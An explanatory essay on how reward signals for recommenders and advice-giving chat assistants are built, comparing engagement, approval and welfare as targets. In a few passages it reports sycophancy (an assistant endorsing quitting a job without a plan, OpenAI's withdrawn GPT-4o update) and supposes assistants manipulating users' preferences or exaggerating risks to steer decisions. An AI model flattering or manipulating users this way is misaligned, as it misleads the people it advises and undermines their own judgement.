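# Defining the quality of advice as a reward signal for recommender and advisory systems

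## What a reward signal does in a system that gives advice

A reward signal is a number that a learning system is trained to increase. Engineers use one when they cannot specify the right behaviour in advance but can score an attempt afterwards. Recommenders and advisory systems both learn this way. A recommender selects and orders items for a user, such as videos, posts or products. An advisory system, now usually a chat assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, tells a person what to do or how to decide. For both, developers base much of the reward on what large numbers of users click, watch, rate or come back to, so how well these systems serve users depends heavily on how closely those reactions match the users' actual interests.

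People bring serious decisions to these systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked for personal guidance about what they specifically should do. Of those requests, 27% were about health and wellness and 26% were about careers.

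### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat starts with no rule and switches the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the actions that led to reward more frequent, and after many rounds the thermostat settles on something like "on below 70, off above". The trained rule that picks the action is called the policy, and in larger systems the policy is a trained model.

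Designers write only the reward, and training derives the policy from it, so the policy inherits any mistake in the reward. If they reward a heating system for keeping a thermometer at 70 degrees but mount the thermometer directly over the heater, training produces a policy that keeps the thermometer at 70 and leaves the room cold. The thermometer's reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

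The same terms apply to a chat assistant as to the thermostat. When a user asks "Should I leave my job to start a business?", the policy is the language model that answers. In training, the model writes several candidate answers. One urges the user to resign and trust their instincts, another recommends staying until the business has paying customers, a third first asks about savings and dependants, and a fourth gives a bland list of pros and cons. A second piece of software, the reward model, then scores each answer. Training generates far more answers than people could rate, so developers train the reward model to predict scores for answers that nobody has rated.

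The scores then change the policy. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each candidate with the others in its group. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the adjustment as the candidate's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the adjustments are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing to the update. The process then repeats with the next question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same general process for ChatGPT's training.

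A thermostat's heater changes the room, and its reward depends on the room. But in the standard set-up for chat models, as Lambert describes it, the question comes from a stored collection, the answer doesn't affect which question comes next, and the whole text earns a single score. No one acts on the advice during training, so it doesn't lead anyone to resign or cause a business to open or fail.

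A recommender follows the same steps with items instead of answers. Suppose the same user opens a social feed that evening. The system cannot evaluate every post, so a retrieval stage first selects a manageable set of candidates. A ranking stage then scores them, and a re-ranking stage may adjust the final list, for instance to keep it varied. According to xAI's documentation for the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search across a global pool of posts. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and a weighted combination of those predictions gives the final score. A founder's story about quitting a bank job may well outscore a sober post on how many new firms fail, if this user tends to react to such stories.

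The user's behavior that evening, such as scrolling past one post and lingering on another, can then serve as training data, and the next version of the model gives higher scores to posts like those that held attention. Some recent recommenders feed scores back into training more directly. Zheng and colleagues, a team largely from the University of Science and Technology of China and the video platform Kuaishou, train a model that generates the identifier of the next item much as a chat model generates words. A scoring model that no longer changes, called a frozen "teacher", rates the candidates. The model can be updated in the same way whether the candidate is a video or a paragraph about quitting.

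### Feedback, and how much it is worth

Both loops depend on evidence about people. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a judgement: a click, watch time, or a return visit. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, with a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Chat adds other implicit signals, such as a user asking the same question again. Lambert warns that developers may adopt these signals without examining how the measurements interact with the setting they come from.

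The strength of feedback as evidence of what a user values seems to depend about as much on effort as on intention. A purchase is implicit feedback, but it costs money, so it can be stronger evidence than a like, which is explicit but takes a fraction of a second. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats a like as better evidence than a click that a user values an item. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025), an expert report on recommender design, groups likes with clicks and passive scrolling as weak signals, and counts a long comment or a purchase as stronger. The two rankings are compatible, since a like can be better evidence than a click and still be poor evidence.

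### Learning from comparisons

For chat answers, the usual explicit judgement is a comparison. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which most people find far easier than writing a good answer themselves. The reward model has to turn a large pile of such choices into a score for each answer. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength and assumes that the choices people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. In the form that reward models use:

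P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A, which recommends waiting for paying customers, scores 1.5, and answer B, which recommends resigning, scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

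Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a penalty, which for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen over B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, the update raises B's score relative to A's. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. By the end, the reward model has learned which features of a text are associated with being chosen, so it can score answers that no rater has seen.

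The 73% depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The scale therefore has no fixed zero and no level at which an answer becomes good enough to act on. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in the data is the one that beat its rival, and both may be wrong. If all the answers being compared are reckless, a reward model will still rank them. Raters also disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the fitted score as the output of one particular rule for combining their preferences, rather than as a neutral "human preference".

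A rater hired to compare answers about quitting a job doesn't have to live with the result. The person who asked does, but may also prefer to hear yes. Lambert says it is still unsettled whether the person who asks a question should also pick the winning answer, an issue he traces to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The worry is sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant. Some developers remove people from the judging. To train newer models on relationship questions, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed the company's written principles.

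Companies use user reactions again after training, in A/B tests. They give one randomly chosen group of users the new version and another group the old one, then compare the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch and looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A measure that is not part of the reward can therefore still shape the product by influencing which candidate model is released. This happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew for sycophancy.

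### Behaviour, approval and welfare

Clicks, comparisons and test results record different things about people. Behaviour is what the user does. Approval is how favourably the user rates the advice, usually immediately. Welfare is how well the user's life goes as a result of the advice. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, but on any of the main accounts it can differ from approval.

| | The career question | The evening's feed | When a developer can see it |
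|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Six follow-up questions, and a return visit the next day | Two hours of scrolling | At once |
| Approval | A thumbs-up on the answer | A like, or "satisfied" in a survey | At once, if the user bothers to respond |
| Welfare | How the next few years go, compared with staying in the job | Whether the user is better off for having spent the evening this way | Late, and often never |

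People can engage more with content they like less. In a 2018 note that the Knight-Georgetown Institute quotes, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Milli and colleagues give some ordinary reasons why people engage with content they don't like: they reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

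Users can also approve of advice that is bad for them. As an example of sycophancy, Anthropic describes an assistant agreeing that quitting your job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A user who has already half decided to quit may rate that answer highly.

More use can even be a bad sign. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product often means it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats returning as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But this is another behavioural measure, and a user who has become dependent on ChatGPT would score as well on it as one it has helped.

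Training often ignores these gaps. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, observes that Bradley-Terry training and engagement maximisation both assume consistent preferences, roughly that people pick things or spend time on them in proportion to how much they truly want them. In one of Shirali's counterexamples, a worker opens a music service to hear something calm but also loves a certain singer. A service that maximises listening time will play that singer, because the songs keep the worker listening for longer, even though they get in the way of the work.

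*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that economists have long argued over whether to aim at what people choose or at what leaves them better off. There is a good case for choice, because users know their own circumstances and a developer who overrides their clicks replaces their judgement with a stranger's. The case seems much stronger for a considered purchase than for a video that autoplays after eight others.

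### Why advice is harder to score than a chess move

OpenAI writes of ChatGPT that "defining the correct set of reward signals is a difficult question." It considers several things, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. A grader can judge most of this from the text, and users' reactions show whether they like the answer, so OpenAI doesn't need to wait to see what the user did next.

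For some tasks the wait is short or unnecessary. A chess engine plays to the end of the game and gets a win, a draw or a loss. A program passes or fails its unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code does what it should. At the other extreme, Lambert asks which of two short poems about a goldfish is better, a question that, unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", has no clear right answer. The career question falls between the two, because there is presumably a fact about how leaving the job would turn out, but nobody can look it up at the time.

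The results of advice take time to appear. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being a major open problem for recommenders and puts the relevant time frame at months to years. It also lists the difficulty of defining well-being for a given context and measuring it in a live product. By the time a new business has become established or closed, the developer has probably replaced the model that gave the advice, and an illness or a rise in interest rates may have affected the result more than the advice did.

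Even knowing how things turned out is not enough to judge the advice. Suppose the business fails after eighteen months. The advice to leave was a mistake only if staying would have gone better, and the user can't go back and stay. A chess engine, by contrast, can return to the same position and try another move, and a programmer can run a second version of the code against the same tests. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines regret as what the user lost by following the recommendation. This is close to what we want to know about an adviser, but calculating it requires an estimate of how the user's life would have gone otherwise.

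Chat transcripts provide little evidence of what effect advice had. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. About 22% of people mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, so even when someone visibly changes course, the assistant may not be the cause.

Advice also depends on adherence: it has an effect only if the user follows it, whereas a chess move takes effect as soon as the engine makes it. An excellent plan that the user ignores may produce the same result as no plan. If developers rewarded results alone, training could favour modest advice that people will follow over better advice that they won't, and it isn't obvious that this would be wrong. OpenAI has also decided that ChatGPT should help the user think through a question like "Should I break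 up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. That is easy to defend on grounds of autonomy, but it leaves no recommended action whose result anyone could grade.

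## What it could mean for advice to be good

Advice can reasonably be judged by its results, by what happens when people follow it only partly, by whether the user would endorse it with full information, or by the care the adviser took. These definitions often agree, but when they rank two answers differently, rewarding one definition will train a different system from rewarding another.

### Results, compared with no advice

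The simplest definition is the difference that the advice makes, on average, to the user's welfare:

V(r) = E[W | the user receives advice r] − E[W | the user receives no advice]

Here W is the user's welfare and E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the information available when the advice was given. Using only that information means that advice isn't judged bad because of bad luck.

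In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, then operating gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. Advising him to operate is therefore worth 3.8 years plus the pain relief, if he would otherwise have declined. The advice is good even for the patients who die from the operation.

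On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the same odds as the physician. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger gap, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful decisions higher. Users who rate advice after learning how it turned out will probably also favor advice that turned out well.

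A bad outcome is still some evidence of a bad decision. Suppose careful surgeons lose 8% of such patients and careless ones lose 20%. One death multiplies the odds that a surgeon is careless by 2.5, which is a reason to look closer but proves little. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are informative when the judge knows less than the decision maker did, and when there are outcomes from a series of similar decisions. A chat assistant may answer the career question thousands of times, so a developer could in principle learn a lot from the average result, though almost nothing from one failed business.

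The other half of the formula, welfare without the advice, is easy to neglect. People without an AI adviser look things up, order tests or ask a friend. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that perfectly accurate advice can make decisions worse by ending that search. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient is severely ill (a 10% chance), 1 if the patient is at low risk (30%), and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes the treatment harmful (60%). Withholding treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, at a testing cost of 0.244.

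Now suppose an AI system flags every severe case and nobody else. The doctor treats the flagged patients. For everyone else, treatment looks bad on average and further tests no longer seem worth their cost, so the doctor sends them home. The decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, about 17.6% less than before, because the tests used to identify some low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment. The doctor saves the whole cost of testing and is better off overall, but the patients are worse off. If someone is deciding about their own job, the saved effort is part of their welfare and belongs in W. But when one person searches and another lives with the decision, it matters a great deal whose welfare W measures. The result is theoretical, and Chen and colleagues also prove that this kind of harm cannot arise when the decision depends on only two possible states of the world.

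### Regret from the user's side

Regret, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* uses the term, is the same comparison turned round. The paper applies it to outings such as restaurants and museums, where a disappointed user cannot get the travel time back, and scores an outing by its enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. It is less clear about what to compare the outing with. Its abstract describes regret relative to the user's own best alternative, while its formula compares the recommendation with the best place available anywhere:

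Regret against own choice = U(own choice) − U(recommended place)

Regret against the best option = U(best place available) − U(recommended place)

Suppose the user would have picked a café worth 5, the app recommends one worth 7, and the best in town is worth 9. Regret is −2 measured against the user's own choice and +2 measured against the best café. If users follow the recommendation, the first measure is the value of advice with its sign reversed. The second shows a loss even though the app left the user better off. It is useful for comparing two recommenders, but it seems the wrong standard for deciding whether to recommend anything.

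The paper tests its approach on 250 simulated travellers. A standard recommender, which ranks places by signals such as popularity and proximity, left 39.7% of them worse off than their own choice would have, and 43.8% better off. A version that made only suggestions with low expected regret left 31.3% worse off and 51.8% better off. It made no suggestion on 45% of occasions, against 33% for the standard one. The formula gives making no suggestion a value of zero, which is higher than the value of advice that leaves a traveller worse off. These figures could be calculated only because the programmers set what each outing was worth to each traveller and could rerun the same evening without the recommendation.

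### Advice that people don't follow

Suppose a user wants to get fitter. A strict training programme would be worth 10 to anyone who followed it, but only 20% of users would. A daily walk is worth 4, and 75% would take it up. If people who ignore the advice simply carry on as before, the expected gains are:

Strict programme: 0.20 × 10 = 2

Daily walk: 0.75 × 4 = 3

Judged by results alone, the walk is the better advice, even though following the programme would do more good. The programme would need 30% adherence to match the walk's results.

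This ranking can change depending on what the user would do by default. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* argues that this default is the key consideration. Suppose a different user already exercises a little, which is worth 2. The programme now adds 8 and the walk adds 2, so the expected gains are 1.6 and 1.5, and the programme is slightly better. The theorem behind the paper's argument assumes that people comply at least as readily with better recommendations. If that were always true, the best action would also be at least as likely to be followed as any other, but in practice good advice is often harder to follow, so the two goals conflict.

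It also matters who follows the advice. If the 20% who stick with the strict programme are the people it suits best, and they gain 16 each rather than 10, its expected gain is 3.2, which is again higher than the walk's.

The arithmetic so far treats ignored advice as harmless, but following only part of a plan can do harm. Someone might resign as advised but ignore the advice to cut their spending first. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with an adherence level θ, the probability that the person follows the advice at each step rather than their old habit. In one of their examples, the old habit is worth 0.50 and the recommended plan is worth 0.55 if followed throughout. The plan leads through an unfamiliar situation, such as a new treatment, in which the person's old habits are harmful. Recommending the plan is worth 0.50 + θ(θ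 − 0.95). At θ = 0.5 this is 0.275, little more than half the value of giving no advice, and recommending the plan is better than giving no advice only when adherence exceeds 95%. They prove that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily large. They also give a case where a mixture of plan and habit does better than either alone, though this can happen only if neither is optimal.

Adherence is also often a matter of degree. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) represents the user's response as a probability distribution over actions, given the recommendation and the situation. If residents always set the thermostat two degrees above the recommended temperature, a designer who wants 68 degrees should recommend 66. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV, uses each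 patient's predicted adherence under each treatment instead of assuming perfect adherence.

Advice can also change how likely the user is to follow later advice. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model patients whose capacity to engage with treatment depends on both what the app recommended before and whether they did it. Planning for these effects made a large difference for some types of patient, while simpler methods were good enough for others. So a walk the user takes may be worth more than 4 if it makes the next piece of advice easier to follow.

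### Do people want the advice they are likely to follow?

Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people to choose between demanding advice that few users would adopt and easier advice that was less likely to work. They called this the advice design dilemma. They described apps for catching a flight, saving for retirement, training for a 5k run and living more healthily. In one version, the demanding advice had a 90% chance of success but only 15% of users would adopt it, and the easier advice had these figures reversed. A milder version used 60% and 45% instead. Of the 817 participants in the main analysis, 80.5% preferred the demanding advice. The share was 89.6% for catching a flight and about 74% for healthy living and the 5k run. The overall preference barely changed when participants imagined themselves as the developer rather than the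 user. One participant wrote that it is "up to the individual to decide if they will follow the advice".

This result supports the demanding advice less strongly than it appears to. The two options swap the same success and adoption percentages, so multiplying success by adoption gives the same answer for both, 13.5% in one version and 27% in the other. Participants were never offered a choice like the one between 2 and 3 above, where insisting on the best advice leaves users worse off on average. Dove and colleagues also excluded 444 people who failed a question about whether the two percentages were independent, and support in that group was lower, at 65.9%. All participants answered a hypothetical question about an app they would never use.

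Still, one good reason not to aim at adherence alone is that people sometimes ignore advice because they know something the adviser doesn't. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a case with two treatments, each right for half of patients. The clinician can tell which patient needs which, but the algorithm cannot. If the algorithm leaves the choice to the clinician, every patient gets the right treatment, for a value of 1. If it fixes one treatment for everyone, only half do, for a value of 1/2. Della Penna concludes that developers have to choose between two targets. They should measure the value of recommending, overrides included, if the deployed system will make recommendations and the overrides draw on legitimate private knowledge. They should measure the value of the treatment itself if they want guidance that people can understand, contest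 and use elsewhere.

Optimising for the final decision can also conflict with honesty. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made numerical estimates with help from a company's AI and an inaccurate personal AI. When the company's AI shifted its figure to offset that inaccuracy, participants' final estimates were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when it made no adjustment. Judged by the final estimates, the shifted figure was better advice. By the same standard, an assistant could exaggerate a health risk to users who tend to discount warnings, and many of them would object if they found out.

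### What welfare consists of

This leaves open what W is. Philosophers use "well-being", or welfare, to mean what is ultimately good for someone, unlike things such as money, which are good only as a means. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the usual division of theories of well-being into three families, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. This view is intuitive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard objection, in which a soul chooses between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, yet many people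 would refuse it. John Stuart Mill answered that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others. For a hedonist, an evening of enjoyable scrolling benefits the user unless it replaced something more enjoyable or made the next day worse.

Desire theorists hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's wording, which specifies desires "throughout his life", so tonight's impulse is weighed against everything else the person ever wants. The theory is appealing because what is good for you doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. The obvious difficulty is that a person can want a drug without knowing what it will do to them in ten years. Many surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives, and Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that equating welfare with life satisfaction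 is also a desire theory, one that counts only people's desires about their lives as a whole. If Plant is right, a developer who adopts such a survey as the measure of welfare has sided with desire theorists about what welfare is.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. This explains why someone who is happily deceived, or who has learned to want very little, seems to be missing out. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, for example, has positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. But someone has to write the list and decide how much each item counts, which is more worrying when one company does it for hundreds of millions of users than when philosophers do it in a seminar.

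The same advice can be good under one of these theories and bad under another. Suppose the user who asked about leaving a job resigns on the system's advice, spends five anxious and exhausting years building the business they always wanted, and loses touch with most of their friends. A hedonist would probably judge the advice bad, while a desire theorist would probably judge it good. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh the achievement against the lost friendships.

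### What a fully informed version of you would want

One family of desire theories fits advice especially well because it defines a person's good by what an imaginary adviser would want for them. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you had full and vivid knowledge of yourself and your circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

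Railton's test is what a fully informed Lonnie would want for the ordinary Lonnie, rather than what he would want for himself. A Lonnie who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but the ordinary Lonnie needs one. On this account, good advice keeps the user's own values and corrects their ignorance, which is roughly what people hope for from a wise friend. It also explains why approval is unreliable, since Lonnie would have approved of advice to drink milk.

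David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could have the knowledge this requires. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never experienced modern society. Someone who has already lived in a modern city can't find out what that life is like by moving to an Amish farm. Sobel doubted that the adviser could solve this by living each life with amnesia and recovering all the memories at the end, because one memory among so many might not preserve what the life was like. He also worried that an adviser who knew so much might regard an ordinary human life as we would regard life with severe brain damage, and want it to end.

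Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how a life seems to someone depends on their character. In the career question, for example, a cautious person and a bold one will respond differently to the same facts about starting a business, and nobody can be fully both at once. An adviser changed enough to appreciate every possible life might no longer be recognisably you, and then it is unclear why their wishes should have any authority over yours.

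Defenders of the approach have several replies. One is to replace the single adviser with many versions of the person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, who vote and bargain over what to recommend. This allows for conflicting temperaments, though someone still has to decide which versions get a vote. Another reply is to accept some vagueness. If your informed selves remain divided about the business, perhaps neither choice is better for you, and a theory that always picked one would be suspiciously precise. Defenders could also ask why desires change with information. If informed people reliably come to want friendship and autonomy, an adviser could aim at those directly, but this comes close to an objective list.

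The objections seem strongest when the adviser has to rank whole lives. Advising Lonnie requires some knowledge of physiology but not of what it is like to be Amish. Most requests for advice probably fall between these two cases. For those, a user who has learned the relevant facts and slept on the decision may be a useful approximation.

### When the advice changes what the person wants

Every account that relies on desires faces the further problem that advice can change them. Suppose that before asking, our user values security, and rates staying in the job at 6 and running a business at 4. They follow the advice to leave, and a few years as a founder change their tastes, so they now rate the old job at 3 and the business at 8. The advice left them 2 points worse off by their earlier desires but 5 points better off by their later ones. Dove and colleagues raise a version of this problem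 when they note that a user's preferences may differ before the advice, when it is given, and after the user has succeeded or failed in following it.

Hedonists can set the change of taste aside and compare the pleasure in the two lives, and objective-list theorists can compare the goods in them. Desire theorists have to decide which desires count, and when. Railton's account has the same difficulty with informed desires, because an informed version of the earlier person may want something different from an informed version of the later one.

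A user's later approval isn't enough to show that advice was good. An assistant that talked a user out of every ambition might leave them content, and a system trained on approval could learn to shift preferences in this way. A stricter test is whether the user would have accepted the change beforehand if they had known what it was and how it would come about. Many people would accept coming to love a demanding new career, but fewer would agree to have their hopes lowered until they were easy to satisfy. This test will sometimes reject good changes, because people do grow in ways they would once have refused.

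### How professions judge advice

Finance and medicine have long had rules for judging advisers, and these mostly concern how the adviser reached the advice. Under the European Union's suitability rules, an investment adviser must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including how much they can afford to lose), goals and tolerance for risk, and make a recommendation that fits. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the customer's. Both standards concern what the adviser knew or should have found out at the time, so an investment's later gain or loss doesn't determine whether the adviser breached them.

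English medical law compares doctors with other doctors. Under the test from the 1957 *Bolam* case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. The House of Lords added in 1997 that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court moved closer to the patient's point of view on the disclosure of risks, and doctors must now tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. Results matter when a patient seeks compensation, because the patient must show that the breach caused harm. Baron and Hershey mention that in malpractice suits people may confuse a bad outcome with a bad decision, at considerable cost to the adviser.

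These standards would change which answer to the career question wins. Of the four candidates in the earlier training example, the one that first asks about savings and dependants comes closest to a suitability check, even if the user finds it less exciting than encouragement to resign. A grader can apply such a standard straight away, and developers can turn it into a written checklist. But an adviser can ask every proper question, disclose every risk and still be no help. Professional standards also tend to reflect the profession's mistakes. If most doctors recommend a useless treatment, a doctor who recommends it will usually meet the standard.

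### What a developer would have to measure

| Definition | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Welfare of users who get the advice and of similar users who don't | Takes a comparison group and often years |
| User-side regret | The value of what the user did and of what they would have done | Nobody observes the second |
| Results with adherence | Who follows the advice, how fully, and what they gain | Followers differ from non-followers |
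| Pleasure | Mood, sampled repeatedly over weeks or longer | A good mood may have other causes |
| Satisfied desires | What users want, how strongly, and whether they get it | Desires change, conflict and rest on errors |
| Objective goods | Health, friendships, knowledge and so on | Someone has to choose and weight the list |
| Ideal adviser | The user's judgement after learning the relevant facts | No real user is fully informed |
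| Professional process | What the adviser asked, considered and disclosed | Careful advice can still be useless |

Some of these measurements are easier to make for a population than for one person. An A/B test in which one group gets no advice would estimate V directly, if the developer compared the groups' welfare rather than their ratings or usage. The average for the advised group includes everyone who ignored the advice or followed only part of it. The method also works for a response that recommends nothing, such as ChatGPT's help in thinking through a break-up. The developer still has to choose a measure of welfare, and an average doesn't show whether a particular user should have stayed in the relationship.

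## How recommenders turn clicks and watch time into a reward

Recommender companies hold enormous records of what users did but rarely measure how those users' lives are going. Most of the large companies turn these records into a reward in roughly the same way.

### From a log to a ranked feed

The process starts with a log of impressions, each of which is one showing of one item to one user. The log stores what the system showed, where it appeared on the screen, and what the user did next. One row might record that the founder's story about quitting a bank job appeared third, and that our user looked at it for 22 seconds, liked it and didn't reply.

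Engineers train a model on a very large number of these rows to predict each action separately. Given a user and a post, the model estimates the probability of a like, of a reply, of a tap on "not interested", and so on. A formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P("not interested") + …

The company sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, using negative weights for unwelcome actions. If each action is worth its weight, the reward for showing a post is the sum of the weights of the actions the user takes, and the score is the expected value of that reward. The system sorts the candidate posts by score, shows the highest and logs the reactions. The company normally runs an A/B test before changing a weight for everyone.

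In 2021 the journalist Ben Smith used an internal document to describe TikTok's scoring formula in the *New York Times*. The formula adds up predicted likes, comments, plays and playtime, each multiplied by a value.

X's weights from August 2026 are enough for a worked example. The probabilities below are invented, and the sum leaves out X's other terms.

| Action | Weight | Founder's story | Sober post on failure rates |
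|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.090 | 0.078 |

The founder's story gains 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 from the welcome actions and loses 0.13 from the unwelcome one, which puts it narrowly ahead of the sober post. By early December, X had changed the "not interested" weight to −55.72. That change alone puts the story at 0.053, behind the sober post at 0.072. The order reverses once the weight falls below −48, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same.

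### Predicting watch time

A formula based on clicks can reward a misleading thumbnail as much as a good video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube predicted viewing time instead, with a small change to logistic regression.

Logistic regression is a standard tool for predicting a yes or a no, such as whether a user will click. It learns a probability p, or equivalently the odds p / (1 − p). Normally every impression counts once in training. YouTube's engineers made each clicked impression count in proportion to T, the time the user went on to watch, and left each unclicked impression counting once. Suppose N impressions look identical to the model and k of them led to a click. Training then looks for the p that minimises

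−ΣT × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

where ΣT is the total time watched. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = ΣT / (N − k)

YouTube wanted to estimate the average watch time per impression, E[T] = ΣT / N, where N is the number of impressions and unclicked impressions count as zero. If k impressions are clicked, the click rate is P = k / N and the learned odds equal E[T] / (1 − P). Most impressions don't lead to a click, so 1 − P is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so exponentiating it gives a ranking score.

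If a tutorial gets 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions and viewers stay ten minutes on average, its expected watch time is 0.200 minutes per impression and its learned odds are 200 / 980 = 0.204. If a clickbait video gets 80 clicks from 1,000 impressions but viewers leave after a minute, its expected watch time is 0.080 minutes per impression and its odds are 80 / 920 = 0.087. Ranking by clicks would give the clickbait four times the tutorial's score, but ranking by the odds puts the tutorial well ahead. The odds overestimate expected watch time more for items with higher click rates, by about 9% for the clickbait and by a factor of two for anything that half of users click.

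Watch time is a better proxy than clicks for whether a video gave viewers what its thumbnail led them to expect. But a minute of compulsive viewing still counts the same as a minute the user was glad to have spent, and a one-minute clip can never count for more than a minute, even if it fully answers the user's question.

### The weights that have become public

The best-known weights Facebook has used to rank its feed came out through leaks. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that its internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. An angry face therefore counted five times as much as a like. According to Merrill and Oremus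 (2021) in the *Washington Post*, Facebook cut the angry face's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020, and its data scientists found that people used the site no less.

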